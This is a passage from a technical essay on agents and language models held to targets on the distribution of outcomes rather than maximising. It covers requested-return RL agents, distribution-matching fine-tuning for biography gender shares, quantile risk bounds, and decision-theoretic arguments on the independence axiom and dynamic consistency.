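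Dumas's simplest agent had a setting λ between 0 and 1. At every step, it chose actions so that their average estimated value lay a fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. On bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses between options with noisy payoffs and its choices do not affect what happens next, the average return rose in proportion to λ. In a boat-racing grid, the relationship looked quadratic. He also gives a small example in which the average return is 20λ², so a setting of one half yields only a quarter of the maximum. Since setting λ was not a reliable way to get a chosen return, he turned to agents that carry an explicit target from step to step.

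These agents often missed their targets when they rescaled the targets to the feasible range. Dumas blames inaccurate estimates early in training, which led to poor policies that the agents could not escape once they stopped exploring. On bandits, the agents underestimated what they could achieve. Correcting for this made them maximise in the early steps instead.

Near the end of the internship, he tried training separate networks for the upper and lower bounds of the feasible range. After 100,000 training steps, the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as the simpler rule of subtracting each reward from the target, both on bandits and in the boat race. Rescaling still did poorly in an empty room where the only reward came at the exit. The two networks may have learned about different parts of the room, because the lower-bound agent mostly learned to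 linger in the starting corner while the upper-bound agent learned to head for the exit, but he did not test this explanation. He concluded that the results were promising on bandits but the method was not stable enough to replace maximising agents.

The subtraction rule records the same information as the DeepMind team's running total, with the sign reversed. Dumas's agent looks for actions whose average value equals the remaining target, but it has no way to respond if earlier luck has made that target unreachable. The newer agents learn a return distribution for each combination of state and total, so they can account for such cases in advance.

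### Tests on a small grid

The DeepMind team's agent, DηN (pronounced "din"), is a modified DQN. Its neural network receives the running total and an image of the current state, and estimates quantiles of the return for each action. In the grid tests, the agent moved around a four-by-four board. During training, the team started the running total at random values so that the agent would learn to handle many orders.

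In one test, the top right corner gave a reward of 2 and the bottom left corner gave a reward of −1, with a discount factor of 0.997. The team trained 30 agents and ran each for 200 episodes per requested return. When told to deliver returns of 7, 5, 3 and 1, the agents averaged 6.95, 4.98, 3.00 and 1.01. For negative requests down to −8, the average miss was at most 0.15. Some misses were unavoidable because discounting makes many exact returns impossible. When the team asked the agents to repeat returns they had just produced, they came within about 0.03 every time.

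With a discount factor of 1/2 and no negative rewards, the agents also learned to lower their return by waiting. A reward of 2 on the third move counts as 0.5, and each further step of waiting halves that value. The agents matched all five requested returns, from 1 down to about 0.06, to two decimal places. Neither grid contained chance events, so these tests show that the agents can deliver a requested return but not how they would balance mean against spread.

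A test of expected shortfall did include random rewards. A safe corner gave a reward of 1, and a risky one gave 3 but could only be reached through a cell that deducted 2 half the time. The team varied only the share of worst cases that counted, and calculated the starting total from it. The same trained agents mostly chose the safe corner when the share was small, and chose the risky one more often as it grew. Before discounting, the risky route gives a total of either 3 or 1, so for a very cautious agent the safe corner is only slightly better, because of discounting.

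Sometimes the agents collected nothing, which is never optimal here. The team traces this to errors in the estimates, which can make every action seem to meet the threshold, so the agent picks one at random. Discounting also pushes a negative running total further from zero at each step, until no future reward can make up for it.

Agents can also have no basis for choosing an action when a target really is out of reach. In a test that rewarded only the best cases, the agents took the riskiest path, which gave a return of about 4.5 one time in eight. If the first gamble failed, the top return was no longer possible, so all actions scored the same and the agents moved at random.

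The agents had more trouble when told to collect at least a given return in as few steps as possible. The score counted each unit of shortfall as heavily as 50 steps. For a minimum return of 1, eight steps are enough, but the agents took 11.6 on average. For a minimum of −6, they could have left by a three-step path that lowers the return, but they rarely did. Raising the weight on shortfall from 50 to 500 should hardly affect a perfect agent, but for a minimum of 0 it roughly doubled the average episode, from 5.9 to 12.1 steps. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the large weight magnifies small errors in the estimates and makes the agents too cautious.

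### Pong to order

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. The return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, after discounting. To deliver a target return, the agent has to score or concede points. The team trained 12 agents and gave each several target returns.

| Ordered return | Average return | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
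| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The team had to shorten the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because later play would have had almost no effect on the discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts about a third as much as one scored at the start, and a point scored after a minute counts about 7% as much.

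Random starting totals were not enough for training on these longer episodes, so the team also edited the recorded data. They replaced the running total in a recording with a random one, recalculated the later totals and trained on the result. This works because the ball moves the same way whatever the total is. They could not reproduce the scores in the table without this step.

It did not help agents that were told to deliver a return of 4 points. They fell well short, probably because the recordings contained too little play useful for learning to reach such a high return.

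## Language models held to averages over their outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so the model is a policy whose outcome distribution covers every text it might write. Each biography it writes is a single draw from this distribution, and a publisher who orders thousands may care about the collection, for example about how many are about women.

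Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set goals for a language model's outputs as a whole. They further trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4 per cent of the biographies it then wrote were about women, compared with about 18.6 per cent on English Wikipedia in a 2015 count, and they wanted to raise the model's share to 50 per cent.

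### Why a score for each text can't ask for half

A common way to adjust a language model is to score each text and train the model to raise its average score. Suppose a biography of a woman scores r₁ and any other biography scores r₀. If a share q of the biographies is about women, the average score is

q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₀

The average is a straight line in q, so it is highest at q = 1 if r₁ is larger and at q = 0 if r₀ is larger. If the two are equal, every share gives the same average, and the model can stay at 7.4 per cent without lowering it. Finer scores make the problem worse, because if no two texts tie, the best policy is to write the top-scoring text every time.

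The learning agents that delivered a requested return could stop at three apples because they observed their running total, but a model that writes each biography separately has no access to such a total.

Khalifa and colleagues therefore put the condition on the distribution. Let φ(x) be 1 if text x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The goal is E[φ] = 0.5, an average of the same kind that the apple shopper's quantile clauses became. Requiring a mean of 1 would force every text to have the property. Because φ takes only two values, its mean also determines its variance. Among 100 independent biographies, the number about women would average 50, with an SD of 5.

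### The closest acceptable distribution

Many distributions meet this condition. For example, a model could meet it by producing one fixed biography of Marie Curie half the time and one fixed biography of Charles Darwin the other half. The SatisfIA planners choose within their acceptable set at random or by safety criteria. Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution closest to the original model, because the original model's text is already fluent and varied.

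They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the apple shopper could use to stay near a default policy. If a(x) is the probability of text x under the original model and c(x) its probability under another distribution, then

D(c, a) = Σ c(x) · log( c(x) / a(x) )

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. D(c, a) and D(a, c) usually differ. If the original model writes each of the two biographies in the coin-toss example once in a billion texts, the divergence is log(0.5 × 10⁹), or about 20.

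The closest distribution with the required average has the form

p(x) = a(x) · exp(λφ(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ is the number that gives φ the required mean μ. To see why, let c be any distribution with the same mean. Then

D(c, a) − D(c, p) = Σ c(x) · log( p(x) / a(x) ) = λμ − log Z

The right-hand side is the same for every acceptable distribution, including p itself. For p, the left-hand side is D(p, a), since D(p, p) is 0. Therefore

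D(c, a) = D(c, p) + D(p, a)

Any other acceptable distribution c is farther from the original than p is, by D(c, p), so p is the unique closest one. Khalifa and colleagues take this result from a 2004 tutorial by Csiszár and Shields. The result generalises the maximum entropy principle, which picks the least specific distribution that satisfies the conditions.

With several conditions, λφ(x) becomes a sum with one λ for each feature. If every text must have a property, the λ for that property grows without limit. If all the conditions are of this kind, p is the original model with the failing texts removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. The user can add conditions later, because moving to the closest distribution in two stages gives the same p as moving there in one.

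### From 10 per cent to 50 per cent

Suppose 10 per cent of the original biographies are about women. Each of these texts gets a weight of w = exp(λ), and the others keep a weight of 1.

| | Original share | Weight | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About women | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All others | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The two groups balance when 0.1w = 0.9, so w is 9 and λ is log 9, about 2.2. Z is 1.8, so each biography of a woman becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as likely, while the probability of every other biography falls to 5/9 of what it was. The divergence from the original is only about 0.51. For a base rate b and a target t, the weight is

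w = t(1 − b) / ( b(1 − t) )

With the actual base rate of 7.4 per cent, it is about 12.5.

Within each group, the texts keep their relative probabilities. The adjusted model is therefore equivalent to choosing the subject's gender by a fair coin toss and then writing what the original model would write about such a person. Any trait correlated with gender in the original model becomes more or less common as a result. For example, if 30 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the others are actors, raising the share of women from 10 to 50 per cent raises the share of actors from 12 to 20 per cent. A publisher who wants to prevent this has to add another condition.

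A target of "at least half" would lead to the same distribution, since any share above half is farther from the original.

### Training a model to sample from it

The formula gives the relative probability of any two finished texts, but a language model generates text one word at a time. Sampling from p this way would require knowing how likely each opening is to lead to a biography of a woman. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second model in two stages to approximate p.

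They first find λ by drawing 20,000 texts from the original model, weighting each text x by exp(λφ(x)), and adjusting λ until the weighted average of φ(x) is close to the target.

The second stage starts with a copy of the original model and repeatedly draws texts from a proposal distribution q, which is also the original at first. For each text it computes the ratio

a(x) · exp(λφ(x)) / q(x)

and makes the text more likely under the new model in proportion to this ratio. In the example with a 10 per cent base rate, the ratio at the start is 9 for women and 1 for others. A hundred draws contain about 10 women with a total weight of 90, and 90 others with a total weight of 90, so the new model learns equally from both groups.

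The new model replaces q once it is closer to p than q is. This helps most with rare properties. If a required word appears in one text in 10,000, nearly all draws from the original model are useless, but a partly trained model produces the word more often. In tests with words of different rarity, replacing q sped up training most for the rarest words.

### What the 2020 models reached

A rule based on pronouns classified each biography by gender, and lists of words such as "footballer" and "astronomer" identified professions. Each numbered run is a separately trained model.

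| Run | Condition | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| 2 | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| 2 | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| 2 | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| 3 | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
| 4 | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
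| 5 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 37.7% |
| 5 | Business and politics | 10.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| 6 | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| 6 | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

For run 1, the paper also gives 35.6 per cent in its text. Every share moved in the right direction, but the share of women ended 12 to 21 percentage points short each time. Part of the gap may come from the search for λ, which stopped when the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single condition, that allows the average to be off by up to 10 points before the second stage begins. Science missed by 20 points in run 2, so the second stage probably accounts for at least half of that gap.

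Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with reward maximisation on 17 other tasks, in which every text had to have some property, such as a given word or a positive tone, and measured the loss of diversity. Training on the plain reward soon produced texts like "performance performance performance". Using the formula for p as a reward was no better, because it trained the model to produce the most likely text instead of sampling from p. For "very positive" texts, the model wrote the same sentence 10,000 times out of 10,000. When the reward included a penalty for departing from the original model, the model still wrote one sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. Khalifa and colleagues' method kept the most variety overall, but on average fewer than 100 per cent of its texts had the required property when training stopped.

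They also compared fluency on 500 continuations of short openings, measured by perplexity, which is low when another language model predicts the text well. Their positive texts had a perplexity of 13.5, against 26.8 to 76.5 for two rival methods. One rival, CTRL, produced more positive texts after they tuned its settings, at 78 per cent against 56.

A further test suggests why full compliance is hard. Researchers trained GPT-2 to imitate 4,600 of its own texts containing the word "amazing". When the model predicted unseen examples best, only 56 per cent of its texts contained the word. Pushing the rate higher made it memorise the training examples.

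### A penalised reward has the same form

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, showed how close the method is to reward maximisation with a KL penalty, the usual form of training on human feedback. If the objective is the average reward r minus β times the divergence from the original model, the best distribution is proportional to

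a(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

A score can produce a share of one half if the penalty turns the straight line into a curve that peaks there. With a reward of 1 for women and 0 for others, β = 1/log 9 ≈ 0.46 raises a base rate of 10 per cent to 50. But the same β raises a base rate of 20 per cent to 69. The user has to solve for λ before choosing β, and has to do so again for each new model. Korbak and colleagues point out that β has no clear meaning of its own, whereas a required share does.

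Subtracting a suitable baseline also made the training steadier. The original version makes every sampled text more likely, only by different amounts, whereas the version with the baseline makes a text less likely if the new model already writes it too often. With batches of 256 texts, the version with the baseline got "amazing" into half its outputs after a million samples, and the original version never did.

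*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) changed the measure of distance used in the second stage. The 2020 method minimises D(p, π), where π is the new model, which mainly penalises π for giving low probability to texts that are likely under p. The choice of measure matters because π can't match p exactly in practice. If it could, any such measure would lead to the same result. For biographies that had to mention science and, half the time, be about women, all three alternatives tested did better than the original measure. The reversed divergence, D(π, p), came closest to meeting the conditions but seemed to reduce diversity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL, gave a better balance across tasks. In a separate test on positive tone, the differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion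 parameters.

### Repeated prompts in 2026

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in four newer models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked about 39 British and American occupations, 100 times each, and measured how far each gender's share was from the target.

Their method starts each answer with a steering token, chosen from a set with one token for each gender. Training sets the probabilities of these tokens to the target shares and teaches the model to write an answer that fits the token. Sampling the token is the coin toss from the mixture described above, now done by the model itself. The hard part of the 2020 method was working out where each opening would lead, and here that is reduced to the probability of one token.

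For an even split between men and women, the average misses were as follows, across the four models and both countries:

| Method | Average miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change | 25–36 |
| Target share stated in the prompt | 20–41 |
| Imitating a balanced set of answers | 5–9 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 50 |
| Steering token | 5–10 |

Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, missed the target by the largest possible amount every time, because the model gave only one gender for each occupation. Jiang and colleagues explain that the method pushes a model towards a single best response, which is the all-or-nothing result that a linear objective produces.

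For even gender splits, simple imitation did about as well as the steering token and beat it in four of eight cases. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because even a fair coin tossed 100 times will land an average of 4 percentage points away from half heads. When the target was the real share in each occupation, the steering token did better in most cases. For instance, women are 21 per cent of American software developers, but one model's share was 8 per cent without training and 2 per cent after imitation.

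The improvement in gender balance did not carry over to longer texts. When the prompt asked for a story about a day in someone's working life, stories written with the steering token missed an even gender split by 31 to 38 points, about the same as with no training. The token did help with the stories' tone. Jiang and colleagues think the model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as texts get longer.

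### Limits on the worst outputs

A model can meet a required average and still produce a few terrible outputs. The indicator trick could turn a quantile limit into another average to train for, but researchers have mostly tested for bad tails after training. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses a sample of a model's losses to derive upper bounds on quantiles and on expected shortfall, which is the average of the highest losses. Because high losses are bad, the limit is a ceiling on, for example, the 95 per cent quantile.

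*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses these bounds to select prompts for a language model. The user tries each candidate prompt on a set of test tasks, scores the outputs and keeps the prompts whose bound is below the limit. With a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, all the prompts kept actually meet the limit. The user can then choose among them by other criteria.

One of the available bounds builds on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the true one. In its standard one-sided form, n outputs and an error probability δ require a margin of

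ε = √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The user therefore bounds the 95 per cent quantile with the 98.9 per cent quantile of the sample, which is the 989th loss in ascending order. With fewer than 600 outputs, the required level exceeds 100 per cent and the sample gives no bound. If the user compares ten prompts and divides δ equally among them, they need about 1,060 outputs per prompt to get a bound for each.

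Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, is harder to bound. With 1,000 outputs, the sample gives no bound for the worst 3.9 per cent of cases, so the user must assume the largest possible loss there. If losses range from 0 to 1, the bound on the average of the worst 5 per cent is at least 0.77, however well the model did. With 10,000 outputs, it is still at least 0.24. *Prompt Risk Control* also offers Berk–Jones bounds, which are tighter in the tails.

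*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), which deals with machine-learning predictions in general, argues that bounds built on the whole cumulative distribution often overestimate the risk. A newer approach gives tighter bounds by estimating the risk measure directly from the sample and adding a correction. The paper also gives an example of a risk limit that is too easy to meet. A program that must not miss the relevant part of an image can select every pixel, which makes the output useless.

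A safety test can have high confidence without limiting the tail of the distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trains a language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm, and checks the result with an upper confidence bound. The paper tests the method on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and reports that it produced safe models with high probability. But the confidence applies only to the quantity the test limits. If the limit is an average harm score of 1, a model whose answers score 0 in 99.5 per cent of cases and 100 in the rest would pass with enough test data, because its average is 0.5.

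## A coin toss for one treat, and whether such goals are coherent

A publisher who wants half of all biographies to be about women may not mind whom the next one is about. Similarly, Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind whether her daughter or her son gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving it to either. The son loses the toss and asks for another, since his mother prefers a toss to simply giving his sister the treat.

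The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which rates the toss and the two gifts as equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson defend the preference for the toss in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They suggest that a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat, so two such chances are together worth more than one certain treat.

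### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their average utility. One of its assumptions is the independence axiom. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, gives a version by Paul Samuelson. For any options A, B and Q and any probability p above zero:

A is at least as good as B if and only if "A with probability p, otherwise Q" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise Q".

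The idea is that Q is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between A and B.

The mother breaks this rule by preferring the toss. Let A be the treat going to the daughter, B the treat going to the son, and Q the same outcome as A, with p = 1/2. She considers A and B equally good, so by the axiom she should consider giving the treat to the daughter for sure as good as the toss.

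The apple goal breaks it in the same way. Its set of acceptable distributions implies a crude ranking, in which every acceptable distribution beats every unacceptable one and any other two distributions tie. Exactly 23 apples and exactly 29 both have the wrong mean, so both are unacceptable and they tie. Mixing 23 half and half with 29 gives a fair toss between the two, while mixing 29 with itself gives 29 for certain. The toss has a mean of 26 and an SD of 3, so it is acceptable and ranks above 29 for certain, which is still unacceptable.

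The goal can break the axiom even when every option has the right mean. Buying 26 apples and tossing a coin between 23 and 29 are both acceptable. Mixing each of them half-and-half with a coin toss between 22 and 30 gives an SD of about 2.8 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so only the first mixture is acceptable.

People often break the axiom as well. *The Allais Paradox*, a post on a web forum, discusses experiments in which people preferred $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but preferred a 33 per cent chance of $27,000 to a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. Let U be their utility function, set so that winning nothing has a utility of 0. The first preference then requires

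U(24,000) > 33/34 · U(27,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 · U(24,000) > 0.33 · U(27,000)

which is the opposite of the second preference. No utility function over amounts of money can therefore produce both choices.

### Changing one's mind at the market

Breaking the axiom causes trouble when some of the uncertainty is resolved before the agent acts. Lotito traces one of the best-known arguments for this to Howard Raiffa's 1968 work. A person draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a prize Q. A white ball gives a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8.55 the person says what they would choose if they drew a white ball. At 9.05 they have drawn one and make the choice.

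Many people would announce that they will take the certain million if Q is $1 million and the gamble if Q is nothing. But at 9.05 they can no longer win Q. If they then consider only what they can still win, they will make the same choice whatever Q was. For one of the two values of Q, that choice goes against their announcement.

The household's robot can run into the same difficulty. Suppose the market has only 23 apples on half of all days and as many as the robot wants on the other half, and the robot finds out which when it arrives. It can satisfy the apple goal only by buying 23 on poor days and 29 on good ones. If it bought fewer on poor days, it would have to buy more on good days to keep the mean at 26, and that would push the SD above 3.

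If a robot reapplies the household's goal to the rest of the trip on a good day, it buys 26 apples instead of 29. Its mean over all days is then 24.5, so it misses the goal even though its choice looks perfect at the market.

In the 1980s Peter Hammond developed this kind of argument into a general case for expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three assumptions behind such arguments:

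- Consequentialism: a choice depends only on what can still happen.
- Reduction: the agent values a plan exactly as it values the outcome distribution the plan produces.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it chose at the start.

An agent that breaks the independence axiom can't satisfy all three in every situation. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* examines how far independence follows from more basic axioms about behaviour in decision trees.

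### Paying for another toss

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Suppose the apple robot visits a shop that sells only crates of 23 and 29 apples and charges 10 cents to toss a coin between them. The robot pays for a toss, which comes up 29. It then applies its goal afresh, finds 29 apples unacceptable and another toss acceptable, and pays again. After 100 tosses it has spent 10 euros and bought no apples. The son could take money from his mother in the same way if he charged her a cent for each new toss.

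*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) has a chapter on the independence axiom and another arguing against resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan. Similar arguments are common on forums about AI alignment. When Heitzig published his research agenda on agents that don't optimise, a reader objected that the idea was incoherent. The reader argued that any agent that can't be led through a cycle of losing trades must have a goal that a utility function can describe.

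Heitzig replied that people whose preferences break the axioms can be exploited for money in this way only if they also act on those preferences every time, like an automaton. The robot in the crate shop does act this way, because it forgets after each toss why it tossed.

The pump also works only because the apple goal doesn't include money. If the household adds a limit of 20 euros per trip, the robot has to keep a running total of its spending and can't pay for tosses indefinitely. The limit caps the loss but doesn't stop the robot from changing its mind.

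### Risks already borne

Machina rejects consequentialism. When the mother refuses a second toss, she can say that her son has already had his chance. According to Lotito, Machina holds that a risk someone has run is gone in the sense that they have consumed it, but that it can still matter to what they do next. An agent who reasons this way compares whole distributions, including outcomes that can no longer occur.

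On a good day at the market, the robot then has these options:

| Purchase now | Whole distribution | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 23 or 26, half each | 24.5 | 1.5 |
| 29 | 23 or 29, half each | 26 | 3 |

It buys 29, as planned. In the crate shop, it buys the crate that the coin selected.

This method also shows what is wrong with the son's request. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a second toss whenever he loses would give him a three in four chance of the treat and his sister a one in four chance. Similarly, a robot that tossed a second time only when the first toss gave 29 apples would end up with 23 apples three times in four, for a mean of 24.5. Tossing again after either result would keep the chances equal, but if this rule applied to every toss, the tossing would never end and nobody would get the treat.

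### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser also buys 29 apples. Lotito considers McClennen's model essentially equivalent to Machina's, although they differ in form. Machina's agent still prefers the planned action when the time comes. McClennen's agent may by then prefer something else, but it decided at the start to treat its first evaluation as final.

The usual alternative is sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it expects to carry out. A sophisticated robot that knows it will apply the goal afresh expects to buy 26 apples on good days, so it concludes at home that the market can't provide an acceptable distribution and looks for another shop. It always keeps to its plans, but it misses out on a market that could have satisfied the household.

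Bradley and Stefánsson describe a similar loss in a case with three children. Someone can give a treat to one child, or toss a coin between the other two, with a small drawback for the winner. The toss seems fairer beforehand, but once the coin has landed, giving the treat to the first child seems better because it avoids the drawback. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never tosses. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people often use coins to settle such matters. In their view, having had a fair chance is a benefit in itself, and someone who ignores the result takes that benefit away. A person who cares about fair chances therefore still has a reason to honour the result.

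Such a reason is harder to find for the apples. Nobody gains from the 23 apples the robot might have had to buy on a good day. The extra three apples make up for the poor days if the household cares about its average over a year, but if it cares only about this week, 26 apples are better. In that case, sticking to the plan keeps the robot consistent with a goal the household should have stated differently.

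An agent also shouldn't stick to its plan regardless of what it learns. Bradley and Stefánsson compare the treat with bets on an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 black or green ones in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they like to know their chances. Suppose they then learn that the ball drawn isn't green. Red now has a chance of somewhere between one third and one, so it no longer has the advantage of a known probability. Bradley and Stefánsson see little reason to be resolute here, since a resolute agent would ignore a change in what it knows about the chances. The apple robot's plan already covers a poor day at the market, but the robot should make a new plan if it learns that poor days are far more common than its model assumed.

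### An agent that remembers its updated aspiration

The planners that carry their aspirations forward offer a simpler solution. Before the robot reaches the market, it holds targets of 26 for the mean of X and 685 for the mean of X². The acceptable policy splits these by type of day:

| Day | Target for X | Target for X² |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 23 | 529 |
| Good | 29 | 841 |
| Average | 26 | 685 |

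When the robot arrives on a good day, its target is 29 apples, so it has no reason to reject them. It doesn't need to remember that the market might have been nearly empty, because the new target already reflects that possibility. In the crate shop, the coin toss replaces the target of 26 with 23 or 29, and the robot then has no reason to toss again.

This agent violates consequentialism too, since two robots facing the same shelves may buy different numbers of apples if they arrived with different targets. But Machina's agent keeps the whole history of risks it has run, while this one needs to remember only a few averages, because each of the household's clauses is a condition on an average.

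One worry in the discussion of Heitzig's agenda was that an agent able to edit its own code would remove any behaviour that breaks the axioms. This edit would be a mistake for this robot because, judged at home, a program that keeps the updated target satisfies the apple goal, while one that starts afresh at the market has a mean of 24.5 and fails.

### Rules that stay consistent as news arrives

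Some goals can survive a fresh start at every step. Weber (2006), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, works out which ones for a bank or regulator that has to accept or reject financial positions. At each date, the rule may depend only on the probability distribution of the final payoff, given the news so far. Weber asks for two kinds of consistency:

- If the rule is certain to accept a position tomorrow, it should accept it today.
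- If the rule is certain to reject a position tomorrow, it should reject it today.

If there is enough uncertainty left to resolve, a rule that meets both conditions has to be the same at every date. Today's distribution is a mixture of the distributions that could apply after tomorrow's news, so the conditions then require the rule to accept every mixture of distributions it accepts and reject every mixture of distributions it rejects.

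Weber proves that, under some further assumptions, every such rule has the form

E[loss(X)] ≤ z

where the loss never rises as the payoff X rises. The rule is thus a single limit on a single average. The assumptions are that a higher payoff never makes a position less acceptable, that positions which accepted ones approximate closely enough are themselves acceptable, and that some sure payoff is large enough to make a small enough chance of any loss tolerable. The last assumption excludes the rule that a total must never fall below zero, which allows no chance of a loss at all.

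The central step of the proof is geometric. Every distribution is either accepted or rejected. If the accepted set and the rejected set each contain every mixture of their members, neither can bulge into the other, so the boundary between them must be flat. A flat boundary in the space of distributions is a limit on a weighted sum of probabilities, which is the average of the weights.

The proof also shows how to find the loss function from simple gambles. Suppose a household never minds having more apples, and let 26 apples have a loss of 0 and no apples a loss of 1. If the household accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of no apples, with 26 otherwise, then z is 0.05. If it accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of 9 apples, with 26 otherwise, then 9 apples have a loss of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Its answers to other gambles follow from these limits. For example, it has to accept a 2 per cent chance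 of no apples and a 5 per cent chance of 9, with 26 otherwise, because the average loss is 0.045, which is below z. If the chance of no apples rises to 3 per cent, the average loss is 0.055 and it has to reject the gamble.

### Which apple clauses pass

| Rule | Accepts all mixtures of accepted distributions | Rejects all mixtures of rejected distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 26 | Yes | Yes |
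| At most a 5% chance of 9 or fewer | Yes | Yes |
| Average squared distance from 26 of at most 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5%) of at least 10 | No | Yes |
| SD of at most 3 | No | Yes |
| Mean of exactly 26 | Yes | No |
| At most a 5% chance of 9 or fewer and at most a 5% chance of more than 40 | Yes | No |
| The three apple clauses together | Yes | No |

Weber's examples include a minimum mean and a quantile limit, which pass, and expected shortfall, which fails. For example, one policy might bring 10 apples every day, and another might bring none on 2.5 per cent of days and 20 on the rest. Under either policy, the worst 5 per cent of days average 10 apples. If a coin toss decides between the policies, a quarter of the worst 5 per cent of days bring no apples and the rest bring 10, for an average of 7.5. A robot that required this average to be at least 10 would reject the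 coin toss at home, although it would accept either result.

An exact mean has the opposite problem. The robot accepts a toss between 23 and 29 at home and then rejects both results.

Combining two limits can cause the same problem even if neither causes it alone. Suppose one policy has an 8 per cent chance of bringing 9 apples or fewer and never brings more than 40, while another has an 8 per cent chance of bringing more than 40 and never brings 9 or fewer. Each breaks a different limit. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a 4 per cent chance of 9 or fewer and a 4 per cent chance of more than 40, which satisfies both limits.

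Weber's theorem doesn't cover exact means or limits on spread, because it assumes that more is always better. But the link between mixtures and consistency doesn't depend on that assumption, so the table still shows which rules a robot can safely apply afresh.

The limit on average squared distance is the most useful rule here for a household that wants to limit spread. It allows both 23 apples for certain and 29 for certain, since each is 3 away from 26. At the half-stocked market, the robot can buy 23 on poor days and 26 on good ones, with an average squared distance of 4.5. The robot can judge each day separately and still satisfy the rule overall, but the household has to accept a mean of 24.5.

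Weber's conditions apply only when the rule will accept a policy in every case tomorrow or reject it in every case. They don't determine today's decision about a policy that the rule would accept on good days and reject on poor ones. The household's quantile clause can therefore pass Weber's test and still fail the stricter mixture test for step-by-step planning.

These failures also do not affect a robot that carries an updated aspiration, because its target at the market depends partly on what else might have happened, and Weber's rules use only the distribution of what may still happen.

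### When a constrained goal amounts to maximising utility

Whether a goal is equivalent to maximising some utility function depends on where the acceptable distributions lie among the attainable ones. In the small market errand, the robot can end with 0, 3 or 6 apples. By mixing walks to the market with days at home, it can produce any probabilities p₀, p₃ and p₆, so the attainable distributions form a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. Average utility is

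u(0) · p₀ + u(3) · p₃ + u(6) · p₆

Inside the triangle, all three probabilities are positive. If the utilities differ, the robot can raise the average utility by moving a little probability from an outcome with lower utility to one with higher utility. So a distribution inside the triangle is best only if all three outcomes have the same utility, and then every policy is best.

For any distribution on the boundary, there is a utility function under which no other attainable distribution has higher expected utility. But very different distributions may have the same expected utility under that function. The household's earlier goal for this errand, a mean of 2.5 apples and an SD of at most 1.5, allows the policy of walking for three apples with probability 5/6 and otherwise staying at home. This policy lies on an edge of the triangle because it never brings six apples. It maximises expected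 utility for a robot that values 0 and 3 apples equally and 6 less, but so does staying at home every day.

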